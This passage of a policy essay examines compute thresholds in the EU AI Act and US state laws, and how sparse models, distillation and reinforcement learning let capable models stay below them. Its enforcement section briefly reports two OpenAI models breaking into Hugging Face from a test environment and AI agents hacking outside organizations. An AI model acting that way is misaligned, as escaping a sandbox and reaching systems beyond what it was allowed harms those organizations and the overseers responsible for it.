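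A later OpenAI flagship below the threshold would also matter less than it seems to. If Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-4.5 is right, that model already makes OpenAI a frontier developer under California's law. The later flagship wouldn't need its own transparency report as a new frontier model, but OpenAI would still have to follow a risk framework. Such cases should also become rarer as training compute grows. Fivefold growth over a year from GPT-5's estimated compute would bring it to 3.3 × 10^26, which leaves some room for error. The leading models of late 2026 are therefore probably above the American threshold, though no published figures confirm it.

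### Capable open models some months behind

The reply fails most clearly for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones, have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Qwen3-235B Thinking is the best example for critics. Alibaba released this version in July 2025, about a week before the EU duties began. It scored 145.3 (interval 141.9 to 148.4). Grok 4, released two weeks earlier, scored 147.4 (145.1 to 149.4), and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 100 times as much compute. The two-point gap is small compared with the roughly 14 points a year that OpenAI's models have gained, according to the trend lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Until GPT-5 appeared a few weeks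 later, a model with less than half the threshold's compute scored too close to the frontier for the index to separate them reliably.

Sparsity can explain only a small part of that factor of 100. Even if Grok 4 were dense, a leverage of 7 would leave a factor of about 15 unexplained, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. *Keeping up with the GPTs* offers another explanation, that developers with less compute train on the outputs of stronger models. Epoch AI tentatively thinks this can narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold. Training on such outputs also helps explain why DeepSeek-R1, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, scored only three points lower than OpenAI's o1, for which Epoch AI guesses 4 × 10^25. Their intervals overlap, and R1 came out a month and a half after o1.

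The threshold still fails when it misses a capable model, whatever made the model efficient, but this does weaken the claim that sparsity is to blame. Without sparsity, Qwen3-235B would have exceeded 10^25 if its leverage was more than about 2.1. That is a low figure, so removing sparsity alone would probably have put the model over the threshold. Without the other savings, however, Alibaba would have needed a far larger run to reach the same score, and the model would have exceeded the threshold even with its sparse design.

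Newer evidence points to the same gap, though these models trail the frontier. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1 in November 2025, five points behind GPT-5.1, released the following week, and this time the intervals don't overlap. In April 2026, V4-Flash roughly matched GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then four to five months old, on standard reasoning tests when DeepSeek let it reason at length. Training V4-Flash took an estimated quarter of the compute set by the EU threshold. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash is weaker on knowledge and on the hardest tasks for agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). V4-Pro does better on both, and DeepSeek places it three to six months behind the frontier.

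Developers reported these results themselves, on tests they selected. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* makes this complaint about Kimi K3, whose published benchmarks lean toward coding, agents and vision and include none dedicated to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A model can match the leaders at programming and be well behind them at the skills that worry regulators, or the reverse. K3 ranked third on one popular index at its launch in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The essay's preliminary Capabilities Index score for K3 is 155.5, which places it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier.

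K3 also continues a trend of open developers using more training compute. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of the EU threshold at the end of 2024, V4-Pro came within a few percent of it in April 2026, and K3 probably passed it three months later. These companies use their full compute budgets, which have grown to reach the threshold. The strongest open models are therefore coming under the EU rule, while smaller, cheaper models such as V4-Flash stay outside it with capabilities that were at the frontier a few months earlier.

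No open model in the table comes near the American threshold. V4-Pro would have needed ten times its compute to reach it, and even its dense-equivalent compute stays under 10^26 at a leverage of 7. The same is true of every smaller model in the table with published sizes. Only K3, and perhaps Qwen3-Max, might have crossed the threshold as dense models, and only with a leverage near the top of the range. Sparsity therefore has little to do with why these models fall outside the American laws, because their developers don't have enough compute to reach the threshold whether the models are sparse or dense.

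## Whether a threshold is a filter or a measure of risk

At least one sparse model, Qwen3-235B Thinking, came close to the frontier with less than half the compute of the EU threshold. Defenders of thresholds can accept this and still deny that the rules have failed, because they never claimed that training compute measures danger. They see a threshold as an initial filter, an easy way to select models for closer examination. How well this answers the critics depends on what happens to the models that fall below the threshold.

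### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler concede that training compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capabilities, and capabilities contribute to risk, as do factors such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Each step loses information. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and compute and risk were not connected in any other way, they would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

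They favor compute anyway because the better proxies are available too late or take too much work. A developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts, early enough for a regulator to require good security during the run. Capability tests require a trained model, are laborious, and can't easily prove that a model *lacks* a skill. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts most startups and academics. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, at 2024 rental prices. Cloud companies could also confirm a developer's figure without seeing the model's design or data, although regulators still rely on what developers tell them.

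Because the proxy is crude, Heim and Koessler want to limit what crossing a threshold can trigger. It should oblige a developer to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as tight security, can start at the threshold as long as the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Regulators in other fields work this way too. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

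*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that without a filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. Most of those tests would cover models that nobody had reason to worry about.

### Hooker's objection

Hooker considers compute too unreliable even for choosing which models to examine. In her view, fixed cutoffs work when what they measure is stable. Doctors can use birth weight to decide which infants need extra care because birth weights will be much the same in ten years. The relationship between compute and performance changes much faster. On one public leaderboard, the best models with fewer than 13 billion parameters went from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years.

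She also doubts that anyone can predict at what level of compute models become dangerous. Scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well, but many specific skills improve erratically, and the laws are often based on fewer than 100 models. None of the governments that had adopted 10^25 or 10^26 explained why they chose those numbers. A threshold also treats two models with the same compute alike, even if only one of them has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

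Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The leaderboard comparison sorts models by parameters, but a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on more text. The models are also far below the thresholds, since one with 13 billion parameters would need about 128 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The safety-training example is evidence against using compute to measure risk, but much weaker evidence against using it to filter which models to examine, because an examination would reveal the difference between the two models.

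Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for, but both sides call compute an imperfect proxy, expect fixed numbers to go out of date, and want regulators to use other metrics as well. They disagree about how quickly the link between compute and risk is weakening and whether compute is still useful in the meantime.

A compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute is only loosely linked to risk, as long as nearly all the dangerous models are above the threshold. It doesn't have to rank those models or measure how dangerous each one is. Hooker's doubts therefore matter most for models just below the threshold, where she expects false negatives as smaller models improve. Transformer's essay supports thresholds but concedes that they may increasingly miss dangerous models.

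The EU's standard is stricter than the one Heim and Koessler defend. Under *Recital 111*, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. A very crude proxy doesn't meet that standard, even if it is a reasonable filter.

### Wrongly caught and wrongly missed

A filter can catch a model that poses no unusual risk, or miss one that does. The first error costs money, but it is easy to discover, because the developer has to examine the model and can show the regulator what it found. When a filter misses a model, nobody has a duty to examine it, and the error may go unnoticed until the model causes harm.

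Sparsity can cause a compute threshold to cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Suppose a dense model is trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a sparse one with 5 × 10^24. With an efficiency leverage of 4, the sparse model is as capable as a dense model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the weaker dense model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. A regulator could exempt that model after examining it, but the sparse model would still be below the threshold.

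The acceptable number of wrongly caught models depends on what the threshold triggers. Suppose the extra duties cost a developer $20 million a year, as the compliance team imagined earlier would, and aim to prevent $1 billion in damage, the property-damage level in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The duties are then worth their cost if they lower the yearly chance of that harm by at least two percentage points, which is a lot to expect for an ordinary model. If the threshold triggered only a $1 million round of tests, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

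A threshold that triggers only light duties can therefore be set low so that it misses few models, but heavier duties justify a higher one. Heim and Koessler also think that stricter requirements should come with a higher threshold. The EU's threshold triggers duties to mitigate risks and maintain cybersecurity as well as to test, so it is more than a pure filter. Heim and Koessler find this acceptable if the codes of practice that spell out the duties base the required safeguards on test results.

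Treating the threshold as a filter answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly, but not the complaint about sparsity, because a sparse design can keep a capable model below the threshold, where no one will examine it. Defenders of the threshold still need another way to find the models it misses.

### How a model leaves the EU's extra duties

The EU has a procedure for models that the threshold wrongly catches. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it can argue in the same notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, which should submit benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, forecast results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture and give the number of parameters.

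A provider can avoid the extra duties by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Pointing to safeguards doesn't work, because the Commission considers that a risky model with good safeguards still poses a risk that someone has to keep managing. The duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. If the facts later change substantially, the provider has to notify the Commission again.

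When the Commission judges these arguments, it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, which could favor sparse models. A sparse model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP looks marginal, even though with a leverage of 4 it matches a dense model trained with 4.4 × 10^25. The benchmark results should correct that impression, as should a description of the architecture if the provider includes one.

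### How the EU can reach a model below the threshold

On paper, the EU's extra duties already extend below 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act treats any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as posing systemic risk, and crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. Under the guidelines, the duties apply from the moment a model has such capabilities. Read literally, the provider of a sparse model that was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and matched the best models in the world would have the full set of duties without a decision by the Commission.

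In practice, the model's provider would not have to tell anyone, because the duty to notify still depends on compute alone. Without official benchmarks, the provider could also plausibly deny that the model was among the most advanced.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. A provider must wait at least six months after the designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

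Annex XIII of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. The list starts with the number of parameters, followed by the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. Other criteria concern the model's capabilities and reach. As Heim and Koessler note, the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive.

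The parameter criterion matters most for sparsity. The annex refers to the parameters "of the model", which most naturally means total parameters. By that measure, the hypothetical sparse model from the first section is as large as its dense counterpart, so this criterion captures the total size that the compute count leaves out.

The parameter count can also mislead. Heim and Koessler warn that a mixture-of-experts design can change it greatly without necessarily making a model more capable or dangerous. The annex reduces this problem by attaching no number to the criterion, and Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment. A large parameter count can give the Commission a reason to examine a sparse model, but it shouldn't be the only basis for a decision.

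The criteria about users fit open-weight models poorly. Anyone can download such a model and run it without registering with the developer, so a widely used model may have few registered users. This matters because the clearest examples of capable models below the EU threshold are open-weight.

### Who would notice a missed model

The Commission can designate a model only after somebody notices it, and that need not be the scientific panel. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three reporting channels that the Commission has opened: for complaints from the public, for companies that build on general-purpose models, and for whistleblowers. A company building on a model, or an employee who helped train it, could well know that it performs far better than expected for its compute.

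The Commission's AI Office can also request the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. That category starts at roughly 10^23 FLOP, so officials could in principle search everything between 10^23 and 10^25 for unusually capable models. But many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, which is what the officials would be trying to find out. Outsiders can download and test these models, though, so public benchmarks may reveal a strong one even if its developer files nothing.

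The AI Office may not have enough people for such a search. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that the office has limited resources and must compete with private companies for AI specialists, so the Commission is turning to outside scientists and safety firms for help.

OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. If the Commission learns about events at such a well-known AI company this way, it could easily overlook a capable model from a smaller developer.

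Early enforcement has also focused on the leading companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organizations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. The investigation began with known incidents rather than a search for models that the threshold had missed.

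As of early December 2026, there was no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, so a designation should eventually become public.

The Commission has not yet used this power to correct the filter's misses, but it is too early to conclude that it won't. The rules on designation have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2, 2026. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also give providers until August 2, 2027 to comply for any model on the EU market before August 2, 2025. If Alibaba offered Qwen3-235B Thinking in the EU when it released the model in July 2025, this transition period covers the critics' best example.

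### Moving the EU threshold

Amending the threshold would affect many models at once. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and names algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. The Commission can use a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't require a new law. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says it could change the number or add further thresholds. In September 2026 the text of Article 51 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* still gave 10^25, and no change had been confirmed by early December.

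Much of the political pressure has been to raise the EU's threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission promised to brief member states on its plans that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by the following April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

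There is a good legal argument for raising the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, because the Act's standard of high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve. As leading developers train with more compute, a fixed threshold catches more models that are well behind the frontier.

But a higher threshold would miss more sparse models. At 10^26 FLOP, it would miss even Kimi K3, which probably exceeds the current threshold. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would catch sparse models with a leverage of 4 at the same capability at which the current threshold catches dense ones, but it would also catch weaker dense models and place new burdens on smaller companies.

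Heim and Koessler see the same dilemma in efficiency gains generally. If developers need less compute for a given capability, a regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with that capability. But efficiency gains also let more small developers build such models, so a lower threshold brings more of them under the rules and makes supervision more expensive. Better defenses against misuse could justify raising the threshold instead. They recommend reviewing a threshold at least every couple of months, far more often than the EU has done.

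They also suggest setting a threshold about ten times lower than it would otherwise be, as a buffer against future improvements to finished models. A tenfold buffer would cover a leverage of 7, but not sparsity and later improvements together. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Even at 5 times, the combined factor would be 35.

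### The American states

California has no equivalent of designation. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 is outside the definition however capable it is, and no state agency can bring it in. Such a model can cross the threshold later only through more computation, which includes any the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to it.

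California has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal either, so it cannot correct the filter's mistakes about a particular model. A disappointing model above 10^26 operations is still a frontier model under the law, even if its developer can show that it is harmless. This matters less than it would in Europe because the duties mostly concern publishing and reporting, and large developers write their own risk frameworks. Such duties suit a crude proxy, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

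New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws don't cover models below 10^26 either. The gap in coverage is largest for developers that have never trained a model above the threshold, though sparsity is rarely the reason they haven't.

California's yearly review of its definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, is meant to ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier of AI development. The Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal and international rules and consult academics, industry and the open-source community. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

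Those preferences closely match Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute, so they make the department more likely to recommend a new number than a different kind of test. They also count against any definition that depends on capability tests, which developers can't run before training. The department can only make recommendations, so a sparse model below 10^26 will stay outside the law unless the legislature amends it. An amendment in California would not change the definitions in New York and Illinois.

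## What other counting rules and triggers would change

### Charging every token for all parameters

The most direct way to remove the advantage of sparse models is to calculate compute from total parameters, as if every token used every expert. Five of the sparse models below the EU threshold in the earlier table have published sizes, and all five would exceed 5 × 10^25 FLOP under this rule.

But this count rises much faster than capability. Suppose model A is the hypothetical sparse model from the first section, and model B has about twice as many experts, which gives it twice the total parameters. Both models use the same number of experts per token, so they have the same number of active parameters, and both are trained on the same number of tokens.

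| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 400 billion | 800 billion |
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 40 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total-parameter count | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Dense-equivalent compute, if A's leverage is 4 | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.7 to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

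The extra experts make B better than A. Moonshot AI's experiments for Kimi K2 suggest that halving the activation ratio in this range helps about as much as multiplying compute by 1.2, and the Ant Group formula gives a factor of about 1.4 at 10^22 FLOP. So B is about as good as A would be with 20% to 40% more compute, but it has twice as many total parameters.

The rule would also catch some weak models. A sparse model with 120 billion total and 5 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Even with a leverage of 7, it only matches a dense model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, but counting all its parameters gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

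If the rule counted every parameter, active or not, developers who wanted to stay under the threshold would probably go back to dense models. A dense model could perform all 10^25 operations that the threshold allows. A sparse model with a tenth of its parameters active could perform only 10^24, so it would need a leverage above 10 to keep up. The rule would therefore reward designs that use more chips and electricity for the same result. Developers could also pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. And cloud companies can confirm how long a customer's chips ran, but not how many parameters the model has.

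### Multiplying by an efficiency factor

"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently training turns operations into capability. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than plain training compute, but much harder to measure. If the factor covers only sparsity, the result is dense-equivalent compute, which would treat models A and B sensibly.

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP then depends largely on the choice of factor. Seven sparse models in the earlier table fall below both thresholds. A factor of 2 would bring none of them above 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 4 would bring five, and a factor of 7 would bring all seven.

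A regulator could publish a table of factors for different activation ratios, but leverage also depends on expert size and the scale of the run, so developers would look for designs whose leverage the table understates. Alternatively, each developer could measure its own leverage by training small dense models for comparison, but a developer that wanted a low figure could tune the dense models more carefully than the sparse ones.

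Techniques other than sparsity would also need a factor. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes lowering the threshold tenfold for models that learn from an existing model. Combined with a leverage of 4, that would put the EU threshold at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the level that helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. This calculation assumes that the two savings multiply, which nobody has shown. Epoch AI's article on compute-based policies, written with authors from Google DeepMind, warns that researchers have a poor understanding of how training methods interact.

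### Lowering the threshold

Regulators could apply a lower compute threshold without knowing a model's design, but it would also cover weaker dense models. The lower the threshold, the more companies it would burden. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organizations with a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 with one above 10^24. These counts must be higher now, since training has become cheaper.

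The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, proposes a much lower limit, in an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Its technical governance team argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need, so the limit should leave a wide margin. Every sparse model in the earlier table would exceed the limit. Many models that MIRI considers safe would also exceed it, since MIRI thinks even today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in this sense. MIRI also concedes that small runs are hard to police, because 1,000 chips are much harder to notice than 100,000.

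In the United States, the dispute is about a less drastic change. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (October 2026) described a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover much smaller startups. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. If he is right, sparsity alone could not bring a model that matches them below the threshold. His objection about startups has some force, since Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs only about $7 million.

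A lower threshold would give more developers a reason to economize on compute. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early critique, points out that developers already try to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold strengthens this incentive. It also argues that no threshold works well in the long term. One that rises with the frontier covers only the largest companies, even though smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities with less compute, and a fixed one eventually covers much of the industry.

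### Ranking models by percentile

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a ranking. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index of several measures, such as tests for particular dangers, general performance and compute. The EU already sets its poverty-risk line in a similar way, at 60% of median income, so the line moves when incomes do. Hooker would also compare models only with similar ones, such as biological models with other biological models.

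The index matters more for sparsity than the percentile does. A percentile of compute alone would keep the threshold up to date but still rank sparse models too low. An index that includes performance would have placed Qwen3-235B Thinking near the top in July 2025, however little compute it took.

Such a ranking always selects 5% of models, even if none are dangerous. If a fifth of them were dangerous, it would miss most of those. The result also depends on which models are ranked. Hugging Face listed more than a million at the end of 2024, and 5% of those is 50,000. In a list of 100 leading models, a company could fill all five places with variants of its flagship, so regulators wouldn't examine its rivals' models. A developer also couldn't know before training whether its model would be selected, because that depends on what everyone else releases.

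### Testing capabilities directly

If a law applied to any model that passed certain tests, it would not matter whether the model was sparse. An earlier draft of California's SB 1047 came close to such a rule. The final version, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million. The draft, as quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, also covered models trained with enough compute to be expected to show "similar or greater performance" to a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. A capable sparse model could have met that standard with far fewer operations. But the draft would have been hard to apply. No known model had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so developers would have had no score to compare their models with.

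A more general problem is that a test needs a finished model, and MIRI argues that a dangerous one may already be impossible to contain by then. Test results also depend on how the model is set up. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, so a developer could pass the test without tools and add them later. Some harmless models would also fail, for instance because their training data included the questions.

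### Looking at the developer instead of the model

A company's revenue and research spending don't change when it switches to sparse models. Epoch AI suggests rules for whole organizations partly because they avoid arguments over what counts as compute. Such rules may also be harder to game. Hyperdimensional compares compute thresholds with the size thresholds in American banking law, and observes that companies generally want to grow but want to spend less on compute.

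The three American states already have a revenue test of $500 million, but it only adds duties for companies that have crossed the compute threshold. On its own, the test would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small customer-service model and miss a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet. It might also miss DeepSeek, whose theoretical figures for early 2025 (a cost of $87,100 a day and a profit of 545% of that cost) imply revenue of about $205 million a year, not counting affiliates.

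Research spending would be a better test for laboratories without revenue, since it includes salaries and failed experiments as well as the final training run. A company could move its research to a separate firm to stay below the limit. A spending test could count affiliates, as the states' revenue tests do, but an independent partner's spending would still not count. Under either test, regulators would also have to decide which of a large company's many models to examine.

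### Gaps that have nothing to do with sparsity

Even a perfect correction for sparsity would leave other ways to get more capability from the same compute count. The savings from distillation and inference in this table are Pistillo and Villalobos' estimates, based on experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

| Method | Possible saving in training compute | Treatment in the EU count |
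|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 2 to 7 times | Only operations performed |
| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Includes generating non-public data, leaves out training the teacher |
| Reinforcement learning | Varies by task | Included, except for training reward models |
| Extra computation at the time of use | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Left out |

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The European Commission leaves the teacher's training out of the student's compute count but includes the generation of synthetic data, unless the data is public.

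Suppose a teacher model with 300 billion active parameters is trained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The teacher then generates 1 trillion tokens to train a student model. Generation requires only the forward pass, so it adds 2 × 300 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total. If the student has 20 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated ones, its own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total is then 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 4% of the compute used in the whole process. Its developer could subtract the 6 × 10^23 FLOP by publishing the generated data, but competitors could then use it.

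The result changes if the teacher, instead of writing text, supplies its probabilities for every token the student trains on. The teacher's forward passes then take 9 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the student's total to 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The guidelines don't mention this case, but their general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million, which buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices. A March 2026 amendment removed this clause before it took effect (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A distilled model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is therefore outside New York's definition of a frontier model, however capable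 its teacher model was.

Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a large teacher model in secret and release only the student. This tactic would work less well in New York than they feared, because under the New York State Senate's amended text a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model meant to pass 10^26 operations, whether or not it releases that model. The tactic may work better in the EU, where the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. The larger gap in New York is for companies that train on the outputs of someone else's model, since they may never run a large training job themselves.

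The EU and the American states both count compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training, but an operation used there can add much more capability than one used in pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

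This result also counts against Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to include later training only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose that figure because they regard a 2% drop in loss as the smallest reliable improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute on a standard scaling law (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). The training that produced o1 would have fallen below their threshold.

Computation spent running a model is the hardest kind to count toward a threshold for models. Under Pistillo and Villalobos' proposal, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would count as one trained with 10^26 if it used about 1,000 times the normal amount of computation per request. But users can often choose how much computation a request gets, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Pistillo and Villalobos expect the expense of the extra computation to limit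 its use. Sparsity weakens that limit because a sparse model needs less arithmetic for each token.

### How the gaps combine in Llama 4 Maverick

Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model, alongside its larger teacher model, Llama 4 Behemoth, a process Epoch AI calls codistillation. Maverick's own training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Correcting for sparsity with a leverage of 4 raises this to 8.8 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold. Adding Behemoth's training, which would come to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Meta completed it as described, would put Maverick far over the threshold.

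Maverick may cross the threshold under the European Commission's rules, depending on how much of Behemoth's compute counts toward it. If Behemoth supplied its probabilities for all of Maverick's roughly 22 trillion tokens, those forward passes took 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the threshold without any correction for sparsity. But the two models trained together, so Behemoth may have needed many of the same passes for its own training, and the rules exclude those passes.

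Adding a teacher's entire training compute to every student's would overcorrect. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, but with Behemoth as its teacher, it would count as a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model. New York's $5 million minimum would have prevented this, but it would also have excluded Maverick, whose training compute costs only about $1.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. New York's clause would not have applied anyway, because Behemoth's compute was below 10^26 FLOP.

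### The case for keeping a simple count

Most of these remedies would reflect a model's capabilities better than a count of operations does, but they give up some of the certainty that makes a threshold useful. Before training a model, a developer can estimate how many operations it will take, but not its leverage, future percentile or test scores. Epoch AI still thinks compute can help select models to examine, partly because the figures are comparable across companies. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first filter and add capability tests to find the strongest models and user numbers to find the most widely used ones.

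New York's legislature also made its law simpler by dropping both the distillation clause and the cost test. It will have regular chances to reconsider, because the New York State Senate's text requires the new state office to publish a yearly report, starting in January 2028, with any changes to the law that it recommends.

Sparsity is among the easier gaps to handle within a simple compute count. Epoch AI argues that regulators could account for more efficient pre-training by updating the threshold from time to time, and sparsity mostly makes pre-training more efficient. Distillation and reinforcement learning are harder to handle because their effect depends on the teacher, the task and the rest of the training process. A threshold of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP that triggered only a notification and a round of tests would have covered Qwen3-235B, at about 4.8 × 10^24, without anyone having to work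 out its leverage, though it would still have missed Maverick.
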